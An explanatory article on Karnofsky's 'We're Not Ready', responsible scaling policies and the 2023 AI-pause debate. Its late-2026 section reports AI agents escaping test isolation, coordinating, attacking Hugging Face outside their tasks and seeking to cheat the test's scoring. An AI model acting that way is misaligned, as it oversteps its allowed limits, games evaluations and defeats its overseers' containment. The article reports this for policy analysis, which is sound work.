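# Karnofsky's "We're Not Ready": responsible scaling policies as a path to conditional pauses in AI development

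## Background: the 2023 debate over pausing AI and the first responsible scaling policies

On 27 October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who directed AI strategy at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *We're Not Ready*, a post on whether the world should pause AI development. He put the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as deeply as the industrial revolution did) arriving within a few years at more than 10%, and he thought adequate protections could not realistically be ready by then. He would have had the world pause immediately if it were up to him, but since it was not, he backed responsible scaling policies (RSPs). In an RSP, an AI developer publishes which capabilities it can handle safely and when it would have to stop until its protections improve. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could still agree to stop under stated conditions,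 and that this would make good regulation easier to get.

Karnofsky had spent the previous months helping to get responsible scaling policies (RSPs) adopted, and several people had told him it would help if he said publicly whether he favoured a pause. The question was reasonable, because an RSP's promise to stop later can look like either a first step towards a pause or a way of putting one off.

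Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page ranks among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), posted in February, he announced that he would explore safety standards that AI companies would enforce on themselves at first and governments might enforce later. In July he gave up his post as co-chief executive to work only on AI, as he explained in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023).

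Karnofsky opened the October post by disclosing that his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Anthropic had published its own RSP five weeks earlier. Under the February announcement, a commenter named Ofer had warned that companies can end up with self-regulation designed mostly to look helpful and so keep governments away. Karnofsky had replied that his wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. These interests could have biased him in either direction, since a real pause would probably have cost his household money, while a mild voluntary scheme might have spared his wife's company harsher rules.

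In April 2024 Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he described the move as continuing work he had been doing for over a year. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's staff to work on its RSP (Mathews and Goldman, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, 2025). Anthropic comprehensively rewrote that policy in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's version list.

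### The argument over a pause

The public debate began in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the key actors. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules for advanced AI. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

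No such pause followed, but the letter made it respectable to discuss slowing down. Some people who shared its aim disliked the pause it proposed. One of them, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, would have slowed AI development right away but doubted the letter because almost no laboratory except OpenAI could have trained anything beyond GPT-4 within six months anyway. The pause would therefore have restricted one company and given the others time to catch up. This writer preferred that laboratories commit to having outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities.

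That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users had long worried about AI, held a debate on pausing AI. *Debate series* (West, 2023) listed eleven participants, two of them anonymous, ranging from the pause campaigner Holly Elmore to sceptics such as Nora Belrose. Karnofsky was not on the list. The blogger Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, included on the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page, came out on 10 October, a little over two weeks before Karnofsky's post.

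Much of the disagreement was over two kinds of pause. An unconditional pause starts immediately, whatever tests of current models show. The open letter asked for this kind, with no training of models more powerful than GPT-4. A conditional pause starts only if a model reaches a stated level of danger and adequate protections are missing. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can coach a novice through making a biological weapon, and the developer cannot yet protect the model from theft, it will train nothing more powerful until it can.

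In practice, pausing now and pausing when a model fails a safety test are closer than they sound. Under West's announcement, a commenter named Otto pointed out that a test for dangerous capabilities is of little use unless somebody stops when a model fails it, so the choice was mostly about timing. He thought waiting for the tests was worse, like walking towards a cliff in thick mist and planning to stop at the last moment. Another commenter, tommcgrath, replied that each round of testing thins the mist. Neither had much evidence in 2023 because the tests were so new.

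Governments were entering the discussion too. The United Kingdom, which was about to host an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies beforehand. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six did so on 27 October, the day of Karnofsky's post: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The government's companion paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), set out nine practices for such companies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", under which a company would set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if it reached one without the agreed protections. The government required none of this, but conditional pausing had appeared in an official paper within about a month of the first RSP.

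### What a responsible scaling policy contains

The fullest early account of responsible scaling policies is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a page published on 26 September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and was called ARC Evals until that December. METR credited much of the content and design to the researcher Paul Christiano, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

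METR defined an RSP as a statement of two things: the level of AI capabilities that a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to go on deploying its systems or scaling them up until those protections improve. Scaling here means more than bigger training runs. METR counted better tools, prompting and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well, since each can make an existing model more capable. A good RSP, in METR's view, has five components:

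- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities which would indicate that further scaling is, or strongly might be, unsafe.
- Protections: the safeguards a developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime.
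- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it keeps its commitments, how outsiders can check and criticise, and how it avoids changing the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

In METR's illustration of how these fit together, the limit is a language model that can walk a would-be terrorist through producing a bioweapon. The developer commits to testing for that ability. If the model has it, the developer must ensure that no user, including its own staff, can get such help from the model, and that no malicious outsider can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer cannot prevent such misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

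METR thought that protecting against some imaginable capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, might require scientific advances whose timing nobody could predict. In that case, an RSP might commit the developer to pause indefinitely. METR also suggested an escape clause for developers whose less careful rivals did not pause.

All of this depends on the tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was new. It did not promise measurements that would reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

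### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its policy a week before METR's page came out, and METR advised the company on writing it. Version 1.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), effective 19 September 2023, covers only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that could not have happened without it, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The core of the policy is a set of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when they handle dangerous pathogens. Models with more dangerous capabilities require stricter measures, some of which apply as soon as the company possesses the model and others only when people use it.

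| Level | Capabilities | Conditions for holding the model | Conditions for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of danger, such as bioweapon information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for ASL-3 warning signs | Current good practice, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests |
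| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense | Expert testers try to draw out catastrophic help and fail; automated detection of misuse |
| ASL-4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2 and thought the next generation might reach ASL-3. The test for autonomy at ASL-3 was fairly concrete. A model would qualify if it achieved a 50% overall success rate on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. The test for misuse was less concrete, and Anthropic was still developing its bioweapons evaluations with outside experts.

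Anthropic wrote that its promise to follow the levels "implies" a commitment to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safety requirements. The company's announcement, *Introducing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), similarly says that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in that case. Anthropic was blunter in its statement for the British summit, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, where it called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

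Anthropic also described how a pause would come about. It would test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The tests were meant to raise an alarm early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before the level of real concern. If that level were 600 units, the alarm would be set at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and the next test, at 396, would set off the alarm while the model was still below 600.

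If an alarm came when the protections for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and investigate whether the alarm was false. If it was, Anthropic would improve its tests and revise the policy before resuming. If the danger was close, training would stay stopped until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger threshold, the company would immediately lock down the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to decide whether to delete them.

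Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It is unusual for a young company in a race to put this in writing, which suggests that Anthropic took the possibility of a pause seriously.

The policy's weak spots were in accountability. A designated officer would report each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's own governance. The company would publish test results "where possible". The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so the people bound by the conditions could also rewrite them, provided they published the change before acting on it. Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic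 had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4 and above, so its promise to pause covered levels that were still undefined. It committed only to defining each level before training models of the level below.

Critics soon asked whether such promises might crowd out stronger measures. Some readers of METR's page worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause, if one could be reliably achieved. METR edited the page in response on 26 October. It described RSPs as a first step that companies could take themselves, predicted that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately, and said it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation, "now or in the future". Karnofsky published his post the next day.

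## Why Karnofsky would have paused at once, and why he did not campaign for it

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that by default he considers scientific progress good and worries about it overblown. He made exceptions for AI and for advances in biology that could help people build bioweapons, because either could transform or wreck the world extraordinarily fast.

His argument that the world was unready for advanced AI has three premises:

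1. There is a more than 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years.
2. If sufficiently advanced AI is developed relatively soon, on something like the 2023 trajectory, there is a 10-90% risk of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with goals that people did not mean it to have), or of something broadly similar.
3. If transformative AI does come within a few years, adequate protections cannot realistically be ready in time.

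Multiplying the lower bounds of the first two numbers, which Karnofsky did not do himself, gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, assuming "transformative" and "sufficiently advanced" AI mean the same thing. On that assumption, anyone who accepts both bounds accepts a more than 1% chance that AI built within a few years leads to a world run by misaligned AI.

That 1% is a minimum, because Karnofsky gave no upper limit for the first number and his range for the second goes up to 90%. Estimates of 30% and 50% would also fit everything he wrote, and they imply a risk of 15%. The 1% also leaves out AI that arrives later and a "whole host of other issues", which he thought could matter just as much and which nobody had really begun to work out.

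The third premise makes the worrying forecast a case for stopping. If good protections were two years away, a crash programme to build them might be enough. Karnofsky thought that information security alone could take years to build up. He also thought that alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, needed breakthroughs he could not put a date on, so even decades of hard work might not be enough.

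One commenter on the post compared this argument to predicting that an asteroid will wipe out humanity within twelve months when nobody has seen an asteroid. This is a fair complaint about the first two premises, since Karnofsky's numbers are personal judgements that he did not derive in the post. He called the timelines "very debatable" and said he had tried to work on proposals that made sense even to people who rejected those timelines. The complaint is weaker against the third premise, because people could already examine how well companies guarded their models.

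*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose's (2023) contribution to the September debate, disputed the second premise. Belrose thought alignment was going well, and that AI is in one respect easier to shape than a child or a pet, because researchers can read and change everything inside a neural network. Training repeatedly nudges the network's weights in whatever direction improves its behaviour. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, since the plan would be part of what training adjusts and would not help the model earn good ratings. With his 10% lower bound, Karnofsky assumes that such correction could well fail.

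### The pause he wanted

Karnofsky described his preferred pause as what would happen if everyone shared his views and still held them after "deliberation and soul-searching". It would be global, backed by regulation, and would stop all investment in and work on:

- general improvements to AI capabilities beyond the current state of the art, including larger language models;
- building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chips, or the parts of the supply chain most useful for making it;
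- new algorithms that could contribute significantly to those general improvements.

People could keep improving AI at specific things, such as search or resisting users' attempts to bypass its safety training. Karnofsky admitted that it is hard to draw a clear line here and that no policy could do it perfectly.

The pause would end once it was clear how to advance AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before anyone went beyond that point. This would require scientists to understand AI well enough to be sure of quickly spotting early signs of any dangerous capability they lacked protections against. Karnofsky thought it might be right for the world to spend decades either paused or alternating between small advances and further pauses.

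Once development first restarted, Karnofsky's ideal pause would work rather like a responsible scaling policy (RSP). The main difference is that everyone would stay paused until there was good evidence that the next step was safe, whereas an RSP lets a developer continue until a test gives it reason to stop.

He had not held this view a few years earlier. He changed his mind partly because AI models had become good enough for safety researchers to learn a huge amount from studying them during a pause. He also could no longer rule out that a modestly larger model, or better use of an existing one, could cause a catastrophe.

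Theft made this worse. A model stolen in 2023 might have tested as harmless then, but the thief could later make it more capable with newly published methods for fine-tuning models and connecting them to tools. The developer could neither recall the stolen copy nor add safeguards to it. Tests at the time of the theft therefore could not show how dangerous the model would eventually become. For this reason Karnofsky thought that training models even slightly bigger than those of 2023 added noticeably to the risk.

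Unlike Karnofsky, Belrose thought a pause would confine researchers to models they had little left to learn from, because people could already align GPT-4 pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that mostly aged badly. Karnofsky's pause would at least have come after that period, and he could reply that much about GPT-4 was still unexplained.

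A commenter on the post objected that a hardware ban strict enough to last more than ten years would probably "effectively dismantle" companies like Nvidia and seriously hurt the chipmaker TSMC, causing large job losses and a fall in the stock market. The commenter did not expect the public to accept this. Another replied that much depends on the details. If governments also required chips with built-in monitoring, the existing companies might keep their lead by developing them. Neither gave figures, but the objection shows how much Karnofsky's ideal would have required, whereas the Future of Life Institute's open letter had not proposed restricting the chip industry.

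### Partial pauses and the rebound problem

Karnofsky doubted that campaigning for a pause would produce the one he wanted. He worried that it might lead to a partial pause, which would leave out some countries, companies or sources of progress, and he described four forms this could take.

Some countries might pause while others did not, and many researchers would then move to continue their work elsewhere. Governments might temporarily ban large training runs but allow better algorithms, better chips and improvements to existing models. They might write rules with so many loopholes that compliance was effectively voluntary, in which case the people most worried about AI would stop developing it and leave the work to those who worried least. Or they might pass nothing useful, perhaps restricting the release of large models but not their training, and the worried people would stop anyway.

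Progress can rebound when the temporary ban on training runs ends, a problem people in the field call overhang. Suppose governments ban large training runs for two years, and each year better hardware and algorithms together quadruple the effective compute that a dollar buys. When the ban ends, a company with the same budget as before can train a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times the effective compute of its last one.

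The fourfold rate is invented but plausible. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms alone increased language models' effective compute roughly threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Belrose estimated that chip performance for the price doubles every two and a half years, which is about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives nearly fourfold a year. She calculated that chips alone would take ten years to produce a sixteenfold gain. If algorithms also keep improving threefold a year, the same gain would take about two years.

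Without the ban, companies might have got just as far in the same two years, but they would have trained several models along the way, and researchers could have studied each one before the next arrived. After the ban, a sensible company could still make the sixteenfold increase in stages if it trusted its rivals to do the same. Karnofsky feared that progress would instead be much faster than if there had been no pause, and that the international race would be more intense. He also thought a ban could end badly if companies found new methods of scaling that it did not cover, governments accepted protections that only looked good, or the public decided that the campaigners had raised a false alarm.

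There is reason to doubt this rebound would happen. Later in 2023, AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reported a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where an outside event halted a technology, its inputs kept improving, and it then caught up rapidly. The search found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record and two years of very fast progress followed, but the record never quite returned to its old trend before stalling again.

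AI Impacts suggested some reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people leave a field that seems to have no future. A ban can also slow progress in the inputs to AI. AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so if they bought fewer, chips would probably improve more slowly. This effect would be smaller under the ban Karnofsky had in mind, because companies would still need chips to improve and sell existing models. AI Impacts still considered a rebound plausible, but not the most likely result of a temporary pause.

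If bans rarely end, though, the objection that a pause could become permanent gets stronger. Belrose thought that governments could probably never agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the powers needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. For more on that danger she referred readers to Matthew Barnett, whose essay for the same debate was about the possibility of an indefinite pause. The worries about permanence and a rebound partly cancel out, since a pause that never ends cannot be followed by a rebound. The worry about permanence also applied less to Karnofsky than to most, because he had already said that decades of pausing might be right.

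He and Belrose had quite similar views on imperfect pauses. She too expected that any pause in practice would leave out some countries and most hardware, and drive the least careful researchers abroad or into illegal laboratories. But she concluded that people should not lobby for a pause, while Karnofsky thought some imperfect versions might still be worth having.

### A good moratorium and a bad one

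Karnofsky tested his views against two hypothetical American policies. In one, Congress passes a moratorium on training runs that use more computing power than the leading models of the day. It is implicitly meant to last until there is a convincing scientific way to put limits on the risk, and the public broadly supports it, though not necessarily overwhelmingly. He thought this would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign yet of enforcement abroad, and nothing to slow hardware, algorithms or improvements to existing models.

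In the other scenario, a president imposes a pause on scaling by executive order. Enforcement is spotty, hardware and algorithms keep improving, and the next president from the other party will probably overturn the order. Karnofsky thought this would be bad.

Neither policy restricts hardware or algorithms, so both risk a rebound. They differ in how long they are likely to last and what they signal to the rest of the world. Karnofsky hoped that a law with public support would signal that the United States took the danger seriously, and that better enforcement, international agreement and work on protections would follow. An order that everyone expects to lapse is a much weaker signal, and developers can prepare for its end.

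Karnofsky had "very low confidence" in his view of the moratorium and called his view of the executive order a guess. One commenter thought a president could not legally order such a pause, and another replied that it sounded at least as constitutional as the attempt to forgive student loans by executive order.

### Why he did not campaign

Karnofsky could not tell whether the kind of pause likely to happen would be better than none, so he was undecided about whether to campaign for any particular policy. He thought at least someone should try, partly to find out how far campaigners could mobilise the public. He also worried that people would mistake his silence for opposition, and he did not want to be "even a small obstacle" if many others turned out to agree with him. So he published his views and kept working on RSPs, which he thought a much broader coalition could support.

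Several commenters thought he was giving up too easily. One wrote that recent surveys showed quite a bit of public support for a strictly enforced global pause, and that people who worry about AI have a "policy fetish", meaning they assume that only formal regulation can slow a technology down. The commenter argued that a public moral backlash against AI researchers, funders and suppliers could do almost everything a law could, without the loopholes, and might shut the industry down for decades. When someone answered that the technology companies were already too powerful for that, the commenter replied that the companies building general AI employed only a few thousand people in a world of eight billion.

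Stigma can hold back an industry, and another commenter expected AI to end up like nuclear fission, not worth the hassle. But the same commenter saw "no off-ramp", and Karnofsky's pause needed one, because work was supposed to resume whenever the next step was safe. Stigma also works best on people who care what others think. If the more conscientious researchers left first, the result would look much like the honour system that Karnofsky feared.

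Another commenter, who agreed with most of the first half of the post, asked how much Karnofsky's financial interests had to do with his preference for RSPs over a pause. Nothing in the post can settle that. His low confidence about partial pauses fits his decision not to campaign, but it would also have been a convenient view for someone in his position.

### The unreadiness premise in late 2026

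Later work has supported Karnofsky on information security. The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and set out five levels of security for model weights. A company at Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

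RAND thanked Karnofsky, among others, for help with editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, so the report is not fully independent support for his view. The experts also disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The companies have improved their security since 2023, though apparently not to the highest level. In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI that probably dates from 2025, a specialist estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing Level 2 and working towards Level 3, with a few perhaps starting on Level 4. Anthropic still cited RAND's verdict when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The first version of a Level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came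 out that May, but companies still have to build what it describes. In their work on protecting algorithms, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the isolated, hardened facilities needed at the highest level can take years to complete, much as Karnofsky had expected for security in general.

RAND's levels are about preventing theft, not containing the AI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined the attack, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.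 They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Because of a mistake in the test, many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

This is good evidence for the third premise, since one of the world's leading developers failed to contain its own agents during a test of their hacking skills. It is weaker evidence for the second, because the agents were trying to pass a test and, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He also noted that the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended.

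Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, so a law that restricted only model releases, like the poorly targeted regulation Karnofsky described in 2023, would have done little to prevent the attack. But the incident supports Belrose's case for studying newer models, because researchers experimenting on GPT-4 could hardly have learned how hundreds of capable agents organise an attack.

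## How conditional commitments were meant to lead to regulated pauses

In an RSP, a developer makes if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay its work. Karnofsky hoped that governments would eventually make such commitments compulsory.

### One commitment, worked through

In METR's bioweapon example, the developer needs both safeguards against misuse and security against theft of the model's weights. Either can fail while the other holds, so there are four possible outcomes.

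| Misuse safeguards | Weight security | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Holds | May go on deploying the model |
| Fail | Holds | Keeps the model out of use, even internally |
| Hold | Fails | Secures the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough |
| Fail | Fails | Keeps the model out of use, secures the weights and builds no more such models |

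METR did not want to forbid the capability itself, because it expected the same models to be very useful in fields such as medical research.

Safeguards against misuse depend on keeping the model's weights secure. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who steals the weights may be able to train the refusals away. This helps explain why METR would have a developer stop building models with dangerous capabilities when its security fails, but only withhold the model when its safeguards fail.

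Karnofsky worked through a similar but stricter example in a September 2024 primer on if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, a developer that could not provide both protections should not deploy "or even store" the model, so in practice it would probably have to pause development when tests first showed that the capability was getting close.

He also made the "if" more precise. The capability that triggers the commitment, which he called a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggested that "substantial" might mean more than 10% for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

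Nobody can test this directly, since the experiment would involve releasing a real weapon. Researchers can give volunteers comparable laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were simpler, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry, and deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably could not replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might be dangerous or might only be good at answering test questions.

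Cheap tests can therefore show that a weak model is safe, but not that a strong one is dangerous. Karnofsky proposed a safety margin like Anthropic's, with the commitment taking effect once tests suggest the model is near the tripwire. A company would have to stop on evidence that its own staff could reasonably dispute.

### Why people who disagree could accept the same rule

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky described three groups of people who would not support the pause he wanted but who he thought should support RSPs.

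Some people thought the risks were far off, far-fetched or ridiculous. If they are right, no model will reach the tripwire, and a company that made the commitment will have to do little more than run tests.

Others thought the risks might be real and near, but that security and alignment research would keep up, partly because researchers learn more from more advanced models. A conditional rule lets companies keep building those models as long as the protections keep up. These people expected to meet the conditions anyway, so they would lose little by committing to them.

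The third group thought the risks were real but perhaps small, and cared more about the United States staying ahead in AI. They had a reason to like the security conditions, since a rival country could catch up by stealing an American model. In the Carnegie primer, Karnofsky wrote that a major goal of if-then commitments was to push companies towards security that could resist even foreign intelligence services. But this group also had the most to lose if the rule ever took effect, because an American company might have to stop while a Chinese one carried on.

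From this possible coalition Karnofsky argued towards regulation in four steps:

1. More people can agree that certain conditions would justify a pause than can agree to pause immediately.
2. With broader agreement, well-designed and well-enforced regulation is easier to get.
3. The best regulation is very hard to design, so it helps if companies make a first attempt and others learn from its shortcomings.
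4. People can revise the conditions later, since agreeing that some conditions justify a pause does not mean agreeing that no others do.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, added a reason to believe the first step. He wrote that companies and governments are much more willing to give up possible future profits than current ones. The strictest conditions apply only to models that do not exist yet, so accepting them early means giving up little current profit.

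Conditional commitments are also easy to support because people expect different things from the same promise. A commenter on Hubinger's post quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Someone who wanted a pause could support the same plan, expecting a pause to become necessary quite soon. Both expectations cannot be right, so the coalition is most likely to break up when a model fails a test.

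### Objections to the compromise

Siméon Campos, who had been working on AI standards at European and international standards bodies, disputed Karnofsky's description of RSPs as a "robustly good compromise" with people who held different views. Many people more worried than Karnofsky had objected strongly to RSPs, and Campos thought it meaningless to call something a compromise while ignoring everyone on one side who disagreed.

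Karnofsky replied that he had meant people less worried than himself, and that compromising with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. This seems right about politics in 2023, since most of the people who could block a pause wanted less caution. But his reply concedes Campos's point about the wording. Another commenter compared the approach to negotiating with a would-be killer over how many limbs to give up. Karnofsky answered that being a compromise counts in a policy's favour but doesn't settle whether the policy is good.

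A different complaint was that the compromise hid what its supporters believed. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour of the AI company Conjecture had been urging politicians and investors to stop the development of general AI. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they wrote that many people in AI safety privately thought a saner world would stop, but supported RSPs much more loudly. They called this lying, and said it led outsiders to keep telling them that they were a minority even among people who worried about AI. They singled out Christiano, the main designer of RSPs, for "the loudest silence".

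One commenter replied that campaigning for your second choice is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they do not hide that they would prefer $20. Another pointed out that Christiano had ended his silence that day. He had written that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, covering some kinds of computing hardware, could reduce the risk significantly further, but that the world was not united around that aim.

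Karnofsky's post also does what Leahy and Alfour asked, since he writes in one of its headings that the world would pause now if it were up to him. So the charge of lying fails against both men. The complaint about emphasis is harder to answer. Campos had asked Karnofsky to put something similar at the top of METR's page, where policymakers might see it, and Karnofsky pointed him to METR's recent edits, particularly a footnote. A politician who read only METR's main text would have learned that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, but not that some of the people behind them would have preferred an immediate pause.

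### Would governments do more than the companies?

The second step of Karnofsky's argument fails if governments decide that companies' safety policies are enough. He took this risk seriously, writing that regulation would be necessary and "should almost certainly end up stricter than what companies impose on themselves". He thought people who promoted RSPs should say so openly.

He also argued that the risk was worth taking whether or not there is strong public support for rules that go well beyond what companies want. With that support, lawmakers will treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without it, companies' own standards may be all there is, and it is much better if they include a promise to pause.

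This works only if RSPs don't change how much support there is for regulation. Suppose a legislator who is mildly worried about AI would vote for a licensing law, but then hears that the leading companies have already agreed to stop if their AI becomes too dangerous. If the legislator moves on to something else, the RSPs have replaced the law. One commenter raised this point in response to Karnofsky's remark that it felt "icky" to fight an improvement because people might mistake it for enough. The commenter argued that if people do make that mistake, it may not be an improvement.

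Campos thought the name made the mistake more likely. He had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew to estimate the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's ASL-3 level would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1%, some as high as 5%. If the risk was even 1%, he wrote, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling". He suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. A poll of acquaintances is weak evidence for any particular number, but his objection to the name holds as long as nobody could rule out 1%.

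Christiano largely agreed about the name. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk. If the risk without an RSP is 10%, for instance, a tenfold cut leaves the 1% that Campos objected to. Christiano accepted that people could reasonably refuse to call that responsible.

Christiano and Karnofsky agreed on most things, including that an immediate global pause would be safer. But Christiano thought the risk in 2023 was low enough that a company with a sufficiently good plan could defensibly continue. He also tied his support for RSPs more explicitly to their political effect than Karnofsky did, and would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made regulation harder. His impression from talking to policy specialists was that RSPs would help, though there was little firmer evidence in 2023.

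Hubinger was more confident. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which 80% of companies had accepted a safety standard and the rest were continuing without it, because governments could make the standard compulsory. He also disagreed with Karnofsky about whether a pause and an RSP were rivals. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition for ending it, so they should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs.

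Hubinger's plan relied on tests that could reliably show what a model could do. David Krueger, another commenter, objected that new ways of getting more out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, appear frequently and unpredictably. Hubinger admitted his original claim was probably too strong, but thought the problem manageable. Karnofsky saw the same uncertainty as one reason to stop immediately.

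Karnofsky's financial interests matter most at this point in the argument, because readers can check most of the rest but not his guess that lawmakers will treat company rules as a minimum, and this guess happened to suit Anthropic. Hubinger's agreement is not much of an independent check, since he worked at Anthropic. Greg Colbourn, who raised Karnofsky's interests in a comment on *We're Not Ready*, also noted that Karnofsky had great influence over hundreds of millions of dollars at Open Philanthropy, and thought he could have used that influence to support a pause.

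### First drafts and the time to improve them

METR had expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, while the companies found out which tests and protections worked in practice. Eventually, regulators would be able to start from procedures that had already been tried and hire people with experience.

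Campos thought much of this work was unnecessary because other dangerous industries had already done it. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies what could go wrong, and estimates how likely and how bad each thing is. It then adds protections until the risk is acceptable. An RSP instead starts from a list of dangerous capabilities, and METR's outline did not require a developer to state the probability of disaster it would accept.

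Anthropic, for example, had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world by itself. Campos pointed out that this could mean a one in 10 chance or a one in 1,000 chance. If a model did persist, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, require a reactor design to have no more than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

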